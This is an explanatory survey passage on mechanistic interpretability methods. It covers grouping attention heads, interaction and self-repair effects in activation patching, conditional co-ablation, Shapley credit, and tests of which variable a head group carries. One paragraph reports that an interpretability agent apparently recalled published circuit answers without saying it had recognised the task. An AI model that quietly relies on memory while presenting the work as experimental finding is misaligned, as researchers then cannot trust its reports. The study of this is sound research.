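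Nam and colleagues checked the labels by switching heads on and off with the other gates at their G⁺ values. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, and removing interfering heads made it more probable. This supports the labels within the gated model, but a head's role could differ in the intact model, where the interfering heads are active again. Heads that causal mediation analysis identified as mediating task information also had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. For this comparison, they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, because a single run might miss a facilitating head.

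Gating finds everything a task needs, including heads that merely work out what the task is. A contrastive version separates such parts by using two forms of the same task, one to retain and one to forget:

L_contrastive(G) = L(G; retained form) − L(G; forgotten form)

Minimising this difference keeps the model good at the first form and makes it bad at the second. As written, the two λ terms cancel, so in practice the penalty presumably enters only once. Nam and colleagues used six simple word tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. The prompt contained ten worked examples in one form, and an instruction and one example in the other. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

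Gates fitted to suppress learning from examples reduced accuracy on the held-out task to zero when the prompt relied on examples, but accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero. When the task was turning singular nouns into plurals, suppressing instruction-following reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0% and accuracy with examples only to 92%. Suppressing learning from examples, however, also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21%. The ability meant to be kept held up on three of the six tasks when it was following instructions and on four when it was learning from examples. The heads that recognise a task therefore seem partly separate from those that carry it out, to a degree that depends on the task.

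Components can also be grouped by the sign of their effect without using gates. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines heads that respond to the rule demonstrated by examples in the prompt, and uses paired interventions to label each head as supporting or suppressing the answer. The labels stay fixed when the groups are later ablated, separately and together, on 500 new prompts. Using new prompts matters because heads selected for a large effect on one set of prompts tend to look more important on those prompts than on others.

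### Clustering by activity

A third approach groups components by when they are active, without first measuring their effect on the answer. Neuroscientists have developed it in recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and whose units feed back into themselves and usually into one another. They train a single network on many short tasks, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, remembering a stimulus, or reporting the stronger of two. A separate input specifies which task to perform.

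A unit's task variance, TV, is the variance of its activity across the different stimuli of one task. A unit with a high task variance in a task responds to what distinguishes one stimulus from another there. For two tasks A and B, the fractional task variance is

FTV(A, B) = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B))

The score comparing a unit's variance in tasks A and B ranges from 1 for a unit that varies only in task A to −1 for one that varies only in task B. A unit with variances of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B scores 0.8. To form groups, researchers measure each unit's variance in every task, divide these values by the largest of them, and cluster units with similar results. They then lesion each cluster by setting its output to zero.

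The neuroscientists who introduced this measure in 2019 trained networks on 20 tasks. In one network, lesioning the units that varied mainly in one of two related decision tasks disabled only that task, while lesioning the units that varied in both damaged every decision task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) refined the analysis by dividing each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response. Lesioning one of their clusters affected only tasks with a delayed response. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* also uses fractional task variance and cluster lesions, to look for shared and specialised neurons in networks that perform five tasks.

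The method assumes that units active in the same tasks work together, which need not be true. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) trained a network in which each unit connects only to itself, so the units could not communicate with one another. The network learned the same 20 tasks, and its units still formed 12 clusters. The weights on the inputs that identify the task had a similar block pattern, so the units may have clustered simply because they had similar input weights.

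Driscoll and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found that the pattern of similarities between tasks was more alike across trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, and concluded that it comes from learning rather than from the structure of the inputs. But training also shapes input weights, and Khona's units had been trained too, so this comparison leaves the objection mostly unanswered. Lesions don't answer it either. A selective lesion can show that a cluster matters for certain tasks, but not that its units interact, because silencing several units that separately receive the same signal would also damage the tasks that depend on it.

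Whether clusters appear also depends on the activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its activity. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) compared softplus and tanh in networks trained on 11 tasks. Softplus gives only positive values, whereas tanh gives values between −1 and 1. For one pair of unrelated tasks, 74% of units specialised in one of the two tasks with softplus, compared with only 30% with tanh.

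Driscoll and colleagues explain why non-negative activity favours specialised units. Two computations interfere less if their activity patterns are perpendicular. If two units cannot be negative, patterns such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and any such pair must use different units. Tanh units can be negative, so they can also produce (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular even though both patterns use both units. A tanh network can therefore keep two computations separate without dividing its units between them.

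Saha and colleagues tested this by ablation. They scored how well removing one part of the network damaged one task and spared the other, while removing a different part did the reverse. In tanh networks, ablating groups of units scored 0.00. When they instead learned a rotation of the activity space and ablated groups of directions, each combining many units, the score rose to 0.37. A more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. In softplus networks, groups of units already scored 0.59. Failure to find specialised units is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks separate computations.

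Attention heads can also be clustered. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) recorded every head's largest attention weight on each of 2,000 inputs and whether it was above or below that head's median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how well each head's state predicted the others, and clustered heads with strong links. Xu treats the resulting groups only as proposals. Heads could be active together because they do one job, because something upstream drives them all, or because they add similar signals that the rest of the network cancels.

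To tell these cases apart, Xu ablated each proposed group and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size. The groups passed this test in both ordinary models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token, the clusters matched known types of head better than chance by about three standard deviations. But ablating the chosen group improved that model's predictions, so a cluster can be statistically convincing without supporting the behaviour.

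The successes should be treated with some caution too. In OLMo 1B, ablating five heads in the first layer raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for the random groups. But the inputs were artificial sequences, and the model predicted the right token on them only 1% of the time even before the ablation. In Pythia 1B, on natural text, the damage exceeded the average of the random groups by 1.95 standard deviations when measured by loss and by 52.5 when measured by the logit of the right token. Five random groups give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the size of the second figure means little. Xu also used existing labels of heads to choose the number of clusters and the group to test, so the clustering was not entirely independent of those labels.

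### Clustering by description

Another approach groups components by written descriptions of what they appear to do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, investigates each component of a known circuit separately. The agent can examine attention patterns, patch activations and convert internal activity into token probabilities. It proposes hypotheses, designs new prompts to test them, and writes a short description of the component. Claude then groups the components at each text position by the similarity of their descriptions, without running further experiments. The method assumes that each description captures what the component does and that similar wording means a similar function.

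Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that human researchers had already described, including the name circuit and a 64-head circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. A simpler system received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in one pass. Both systems' descriptions were fairly close to the published ones, but the agent's were not consistently better, even though it could test and revise its hypotheses.

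Agreement with published accounts turned out to be a poor standard for scoring agents. Researchers had labelled one head of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in 150 passages of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that rejects this label loses points, even though its description may be better. The comparison also ignores how an agent reached its answer, so a lucky guess can score as well as a careful investigation.

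The systems may also have remembered published answers instead of working them out from the experiments. When asked directly, Claude could list components of the name circuit and their published roles without running any experiment, although it had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. It could also guess much of the published algorithm for the circuit that tracks boxes. To test how much the systems relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled versions. Performance on the name circuit fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so memory alone could not explain the systems' performance. At lower noise levels, performance barely changed, either because the systems remembered the answers or because they could still extract the signal.

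Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that doesn't depend on human labels. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends, and separately those that determine what it writes, then averaged the resulting changes in the predictions. They used this average as the distance between the two heads when calculating a silhouette score, which is positive when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, and cannot exceed 1.

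| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-pass system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

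Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit but usually scored lower than the published groups. Even the published groups had low scores, which suggests that heads in one group are only loosely interchangeable. Two heads that do the same job could still fail the test, because a swap can move weights to a different layer, where the residual stream holds different information. Heads that hardly matter on the test prompts could also look interchangeable even if they do different jobs. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept. It may be most useful for choosing among repeated runs of one system, because the groupings varied considerably from run to run.

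### Effect, activity and wiring

Components can also be grouped by their connections. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* describes recurrent networks trained to recognise human activities, with a penalty on the cost of connections. An algorithm that looks for densely connected units found four modules, which did not appear in networks trained for performance alone. Lesioning any of three modules nearly abolished the recognition of walking, but lesioning either of two of these modules did not harm the recognition of falling and sometimes improved it. Dense connections can suggest a division of labour, but lesions were still needed to find out what each module contributes.

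In transformers, attention heads communicate through the residual stream, so there are no direct connections to count. Researchers can instead compare the heads' weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares their subspaces, the sets of directions that each head's weights can use. This method needs no prompts, so its results don't depend on the choice of task, but they also can't show which heads a particular task engages.

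Different criteria can sort the heads in the name circuit into different groups. Clustering by attention would probably put name movers and negative name movers together because they attend to the same word, even though they have opposite effects on the answer. Comparing subspaces might not separate them either, because a subspace that contains a direction also contains its reverse. Some backup heads resemble the name movers in both attention and output but have little effect in the intact model, so grouping by effect would leave them out until someone removed the name movers.

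By contrast, duplicate-token and induction heads differ in both activity and wiring. They attend to different words, and only the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads. Yet both send the S-inhibition heads much the same information about position. Wang and colleagues kept them as two groups because they wanted to explain how the model detects a repeated name. A single group would have been just as reasonable for someone who only wanted to know where the position signal comes from.

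## Why do the effects of single components not add up to the effect of the group?

A group's effect can be larger or smaller than the sum of its members' effects, because what one component does to the answer depends on the state of the rest of the network. This is also why noising and denoising can give different results for a single component. The interaction effect measures the dependence:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

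In the earlier four-run example, INT = 3 − 1 − 2 + (−1) = −1, so the noising effect (1) equals the denoising effect (2) plus the interaction (−1).

We can also start from the counterfactual run and change one thing at a time. Changing the component alone adds 2 to the logit difference, and changing everything else alone adds 3. Changing both adds 4 rather than 5, and the difference of 1 can't be attributed to either change alone.

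### Where interactions come from

A component adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries information past the component from earlier layers and from other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the component's bypass. A patch changes the component's output but not the bypass, and later layers receive the sum of the two. Because attention, MLPs and the rescaling before each layer are all nonlinear, the effect of the component's output can depend on what the bypass carries.

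Suppose that later layers can't raise the logit difference above 3. If it starts at −1, a component that adds 2 and a bypass that adds 3 would give exactly the four numbers above, and the interaction is negative. Now suppose that a later head copies a name only if two signals arrive together. Restoring one signal in the counterfactual run has no effect, but removing it from the clean run eliminates the whole effect, so the interaction is positive.

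When the outcome is a smooth function of the residual stream,

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome, averaged over the states between the four runs. The interaction is therefore small if the two prompts are very similar or if the later layers are nearly linear between them. It is exactly zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change, or if later layers handle the two contributions separately and add the results.

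This helps to explain why the direction of patching matters more for some tasks than for others. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. The prompts differ more in a task where the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. The correlation for that task was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL.

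Compiled models are misleadingly simple. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on Tracr models, which are transformers whose weights a compiler produces from a known program. Tracr gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation uses only the variables it needs, so contributions mostly add up. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction as large as 0.00001 for any component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a trained language model.

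### From one component to a group

For a group C, let Y(C) be the outcome on the clean prompt when all its members take their counterfactual values together, and let Y(∅) be the outcome of the ordinary clean run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ noising effect(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum covers the members M of the group, and the second covers every subset T of two or more members. Each xINT term is a cross-interaction. For two components, it is their joint effect minus their two single effects. For three, it is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the three single effects and the three pairwise terms. In general,

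xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T

A group of 26 heads has more than 67 million of these terms. Once the single effects are known, measuring the terms' total takes only one joint patch per pair of prompts. But you can't tell from the total which heads depend on one another, and large terms with opposite signs can cancel.

In the task with years, for example, ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0) lowers the outcome by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP apparently compensates in part when the other is removed. Earlier work described the first few MLPs mainly as a chain in which each relies on those before it. In a chain, the joint effect would be smaller than the sum, because removing an early MLP already deprives the later ones of their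 input. The MLP in layer 0 does show this pattern with each of the next three.

Papers disagree about whether redundancy makes the joint effect of ablating components larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that classifies jets of particles. Ablating two heads in its first layer separately lowered the logit difference by a total of 2.24, but ablating them together lowered it by only 0.73, which the paper attributes to redundancy. If either head could replace the other, however, ablating just one should have little effect. Ablating both lowered the logit difference by less than ablating one did on average, so removing the second head apparently undid some of the damage from removing the first. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats non-additive effects in general as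 a signature of redundancy, but chains of components produce them too.

Whether effects add up also depends on which outcome is measured. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a single head rarely flipped the answers that ablating the group of 21 heads flipped, but *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* also reports that single ablations reduced the margin of the original answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. These reductions could add up exactly in logits and still flip the answer only when combined.

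*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, measures effects by the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after an ablation. Ablating six heads together produced only 17% to 24% of the sum of their separate effects. For ten heads, the figure was between 96% and 148%, depending on the type of sycophancy. A ratio near 100% on this scale is not good evidence that the heads act independently, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in logits. Two identical contributions that add up exactly in logits would therefore give a joint divergence of twice the sum of their separate divergences.

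### Removing more heads can do less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the Mary and John task, using counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names. Patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.75. Patching the 26 heads lowered the logit difference more than patching all 144 did on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

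This happens because the effect of patching the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. When it is, patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Once the circuit has been patched, patching them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two sets is the difference between these effects, −2.52. As shares of the 3.68, the circuit would account for 129% of the behaviour and the remaining heads for another 39%.

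### What the sign of an interaction reveals

The same experiment gives an interaction effect for each head with the rest of the network. The table lists some of the largest effects. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
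| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, because its clean output strongly favours "Mary" even when nothing else in the network does. Removing it from the clean run has an effect of only 0.294, since the rest of the network makes up most of the loss. Noising even makes L9H6 look harmful, although it also copies the right name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat this combination of a positive denoising effect and a negative interaction as the signature of backup compensation.

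The induction and S-inhibition heads show the reverse. Their signals about the repeated name do almost nothing in a counterfactual run with no repeated name, but matter a lot when the other heads are also responding to the clean prompt. The duplicate-token and previous-token heads behave similarly. A denoising effect near zero with a positive interaction therefore indicates a context-dependent head. The negative name movers also have positive interactions, but their clearly negative denoising effects indicate that they harm performance on this task.

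Neither direction of patching gives a complete ranking. The top 26 heads by denoising include only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. The top 26 by noising include all nine, but the four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank 15–128 by noising, compared with 4–12 by denoising.

The sign of an interaction is a less reliable guide to how particular heads depend on each other. The four backup heads just mentioned all have negative interactions, which would suggest that each matters more once the name movers are ablated, but for three of them the ablation changed the noising effect by less than 0.02. Head L11H2 has an interaction of almost zero, yet it went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Across all eight documented backups, the noising effects rose by a total of 1.06, and 0.86 of this came from L11H2 and L10H2, neither of which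 behaves much like a name mover.

Positive interactions are ambiguous too. The context-dependent heads and the negative name movers both have them, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with an induction, duplicate-token or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions, as expected in a chain, while all eight pairings with a negative name mover have positive ones. Without L8H6, the harm from L10H7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62, so the effect of removing L10H7 becomes less negative. The positive sign therefore doesn't mean that the negative name movers are backups for the S-inhibition heads. The sign of a cross-interaction has to be interpreted together with the signs of the single effects.

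These patterns also depend on the prompts. If the counterfactual only swaps the two names, the interactions nearly vanish, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. Even with unrelated names, for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the denoising effect varies between prompts by more than its average size. Researchers already knew the groups in this circuit, so the signs were much easier to interpret than they would be in an unfamiliar circuit.

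### Self-repair

Self-repair, also known as the Hydra effect, occurs when other components make up for the loss of an ablated one. Mueller compares it to a puzzle about causation in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. The bottle still breaks if either throw is removed alone, so testing one cause at a time misses both throws, including the one that caused the break.

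Real networks usually compensate only in part for removed components, as happened when Gong and colleagues removed name movers and backups together. The table gives the drop in the logit difference when they set the heads' outputs to zero.

| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects of single components give a fairly good estimate of the joint effect. The discrepancy comes from the interaction between the groups, since 0.72 of the 1.30 appears only when both groups are missing.

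Gong and colleagues also measured what each head adds directly to the logit difference. In the intact model, the name movers add 2.52. When the name movers are removed, the contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39. The other heads therefore make up slightly more of the loss than the backups. They include the negative name movers, so part of this apparent repair may occur because those heads no longer have anything to counteract.

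### Conditional co-ablation

A fully dormant backup head can be impossible to detect with single-component scores from the intact model. Suppose a later layer produces the answer whenever the primary head is active, and otherwise passes on the backup's output. While the primary head is active, ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient at its output is zero, as for an irrelevant head.

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, therefore compares two states of the network. It starts from a primary set, such as the three name movers, which the researcher has to supply:

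1. Ablate each remaining head in the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate each remaining head in addition and record how the logits change again.
3. Score each head by the size of the second change minus the size of the first.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Raising all logits equally therefore counts as no change. The difference between the two recorded changes contains every interaction that links the candidate head to the primary set. With three primary heads, each candidate has seven such interactions, and the method measures only their sum. It needs 283 evaluations of the model on the test prompts to cover the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, it took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts.

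In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation and 67% for the best gradient method on the intact model. The 94% figure fell to about 40% when Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, so the choice of primary set matters. With the name movers removed, preventing the eight top-ranked heads from responding lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, which shows that the top-ranked heads carry part of the repair.

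The method is less precise than a reader might infer from the 94%, since only four of its top eight heads were documented backups. Looking for heads that are active at the same times as the name movers did almost as well, at 93%, without removing anything. The labels also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues originally found the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues defined a second set of five dormant heads from the intact model alone, and the method recovered that set even better.

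Evidence from other models is weaker. On repeated text, the selected heads did more damage than random heads in all eight models tested, but more than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Across four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small, the average rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it accounted for was 0.12.

### Searching over sets of heads

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search that does not need a primary set. The search scores sets of heads by their joint noising effect, and can fix some later heads at their clean values so that they cannot compensate. This is like making sure that Billy's rock misses in the bottle puzzle, so that the outcome depends on Suzy's throw again. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers as a group initially had a larger noising effect than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14).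 Averaged over many choices of later heads to fix, the name movers had the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60).

Trying every set is impossible, so the JuntaLearner algorithm learns which sets to try. Each head has an adjustable score. At every step, the algorithm adds random noise to the scores, patches the k highest-scoring heads all at once and measures the effect. It then uses gradients to raise the scores of heads that belong to effective sets. The value of k falls during training, for example from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads are missing, and smaller sets help to separate the effects of individual heads. After training, the algorithm ranks the heads by their accumulated gradients.

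The researchers tested the rankings on five tasks in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much of the behaviour disappeared when they patched the top-ranked heads (removal), how much remained when they patched all the others (faithfulness), and how much removal exceeded the average damage to other tasks (specificity). Each score is an average over circuit sizes, weighted towards small circuits, with a maximum of 1.

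| Ranking | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head noising effect | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Single-head noising effect, sign ignored | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With one setting per model, the search was hardly better than exact single-head scores. Ignoring the sign of those scores did much more harm than ignoring interactions. The scores in the top row are probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings that scored best on each task and measure. Training on sets worked better than training on single heads throughout, but fixing later heads usually didn't help. It improved specificity in Qwen3 but lowered the other two measures, and it lowered all three in the other models.

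The clearest advantage is speed on large models. Training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. Training time doesn't grow with the number of heads, except that larger models take longer to run. In the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than exact patching. The result is still a single ranking, which cannot represent a circuit that needs either of two heads but not both.

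### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides a joint effect among the components so that the shares add up exactly. Let v(S) be the behaviour when only the components in S are active. In the standard form, given in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) for text and image tokens, the credit of component i among N components is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i

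A component's Shapley value is the average difference it makes over all orders in which we could switch the components on. In the example with four runs, the component gets 1.5, halfway between its noising and denoising effects, and the rest of the network gets 2.5, for a total of 4. The Shapley value splits the interaction of −1 equally between them.

The formula requires a run for every possible set of components, so it is practical only when there are few of them. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to divide one attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values, which takes only eight combinations. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) instead estimates the values by sampling, for an image classifier called Inception-v3. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed the classifier's accuracy, so these values can help find important components.

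However, the average hides how the components work together. Consider three pairs that each contribute 1 to the behaviour in total.

| Pair | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B act independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three pairs get the same credit, although disabling the behaviour requires removing both components in the second pair and only one in the third. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the inputs of models that control robots, therefore measures pairwise interactions separately. Large circuits pose a further difficulty because most of the sets in the average leave many heads switched off, so the credit largely describes networks far from the intact one.

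### Which claims need a joint intervention?

A single-head score measures a head's effect in an otherwise intact network. For example, patching L5H5 on these prompts lowers the logit difference by about 1.08. Such scores are also a reasonable way to choose candidates for a group, especially if researchers keep the sign and measure both noising and denoising effects. Using both would catch L9H9, whose effect noising underestimates, and L5H5, which denoising misses. The scores would still be misleading for L11H2, which looks harmful under both methods but helps once the name movers are removed.

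A low score therefore doesn't show that a head is irrelevant, and adding up scores doesn't reliably estimate the effect of a group. The sum may be close when the prompts are very similar, but checking it takes only one joint patch per pair of prompts. Showing that a group is necessary for a behaviour, that it accounts for most of the behaviour, or that the heads outside it don't matter requires patching the relevant heads together.

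Claims about how two groups relate require four runs: one with neither group patched, one with only the first patched, one with only the second patched, and one with both patched. If the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, the groups act independently on this outcome, at least on average. If both groups help the task and the joint effect is larger than the sum, each probably compensates when the other is patched. If the joint effect is smaller, one group may act through the other, or patching the first may already have removed most of the behaviour. Path patching can help distinguish these two cases.

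A large joint effect doesn't show that every head in the group contributes, because a few heads could produce all of it. To test one head, researchers can compare the effect of patching the whole group with the effect of patching all the other heads in it. This can reveal a backup head that patching one head at a time would miss, if the group also includes the heads it backs up.

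## How do you find out which task variable a group carries?

Researchers test one task variable at a time, because a large patching effect alone doesn't show which difference between the prompts a group passes on. They build a counterfactual prompt in which only that variable has a different value, and predict what the model should answer if the group carries the variable. Then they patch the group's activity from the counterfactual prompt into the clean run and compare the model's answer with the prediction.

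The most informative prediction is an answer that would be wrong for both prompts and follows only from the hypothesis, because the patch is much less likely to produce such an answer by accident. If the patch produces the right answer to the counterfactual prompt, the group might carry the variable or the finished answer. If the patch only lowers the score of the clean answer, it may have damaged the computation in some unrelated way.

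An edit to a prompt can only approximate a change to exactly one variable. The prompt expresses the variable in words, so any edit changes the wording too, as *Compared to What?* (2026) points out. For example, a researcher can change a patient's gender by stating it outright or by switching the pronouns, and a model may respond differently to the two edits. If several wordings give the same result, the wording is less likely to explain it.

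### Name or position?

The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. They could pass on the name itself ("avoid John") or the position where it first appeared ("avoid the second name"). Wang and colleagues separated these signals with six sets of prompts. In every case, they ran the model on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with those heads' outputs on one of the prompts in the table.

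| Source of the four heads' outputs | Repeated name | Where it first stands | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went …, John gave | John | Second | 3.55 |
| When John and Mary went …, John gave | John | First | −0.99 |
| When Alice and Bob went …, Bob gave | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| When Bob and Alice went …, Bob gave | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
| When John and Mary went …, Mary gave | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
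| When Mary and John went …, Mary gave | Mary | First | −3.16 |

Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, whichever name the heads pass on. Replacing John with Mary lowers it by 1.8 or 2.2, depending on the position. The one-word edit in the bottom row reverses both signals and lowers it by 6.7. The two signals therefore act almost independently.

Wang and colleagues fitted the formula 2.31p + 0.99t to these results. Its predictions are too low in all six rows, by 0.28 on average. The rest of the model still runs on the original sentence, so it probably adds a small preference for "Mary" that depends on neither signal.

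"Position" is also a little vague. When Wang and colleagues took the outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moves both Johns by the same amount, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 against 3.56), so the heads don't pass on the absolute position. Swapping the two names changes both their order and the distance between the two Johns. Wang and colleagues suspect that the distance matters, but its effect can't be separated from that of the order with these prompts.

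### Tracking objects in boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, applied the same idea to a larger circuit. They gave Llama-7B descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, …", followed by "Box F contains the". The correct answer here is "apple", and the model got 66% of such prompts right. The object comes before the box in the description but after it in the final sentence, so the model can't succeed by finding the same phrase earlier in the text and continuing it.

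They searched for the circuit with path patching, working back from the output. The counterfactual prompts had random objects, labels and questions, and each path's score was the relative change in the probability of the right answer. This produced 90 heads in four groups, which act at different places in the text:

- **Group D** acts at the label's earlier mention and collects information about that part of the description.
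- **Group C** acts at the label in the question and picks up what group D collected.
- **Group B** acts at the last word and brings in the output of group C.
- **Group A** also acts at the last word. It uses the output of group B to attend to the right object.

Prakash and colleagues then pruned the circuit. They kept a head only if removing it, after some other heads in its group had already been removed, changed the circuit's accuracy by at least 1% in relative terms. This left 72 heads. When they ablated all the other heads by replacing their outputs with their means, accuracy was 0.66, the same as the full model's. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each position had an average accuracy of 0.00. The comparison with random circuits rules out little, because a model with nearly all its heads ablated would probably fail whichever few remained.

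Some heads outside the circuit evidently also contribute, or compensate when others are missing. Without group B, the circuit's accuracy was 0.02, but the full model's was 0.23. Without group A, the circuit's accuracy was 0.00 and the full model's was 0.19.

### Learning which heads carry a variable

We can know that group C affects group B without knowing what information passes between them. Testing every subset of heads in a group for every variable would take too many runs, so Prakash and colleagues used a method from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023). A desideratum is a set of examples, each with a clean prompt, a counterfactual prompt and the answer the model should give after the right components are patched. An optimiser then searches for components that produce these answers when patched.

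Each component gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

w · v + (1 − w) · v′

where v is the activation in the current run and v′ is the stored activation from the counterfactual prompt. At w = 1 the component is unchanged, at w = 0 it is fully patched, and in between it gets a mixture. The mixture makes the weights continuous, so gradient descent can adjust all of them together. A penalty discourages patching more components than necessary, and after training the weights become 0 or 1 by rounding. The result is a mask that marks which components to patch.

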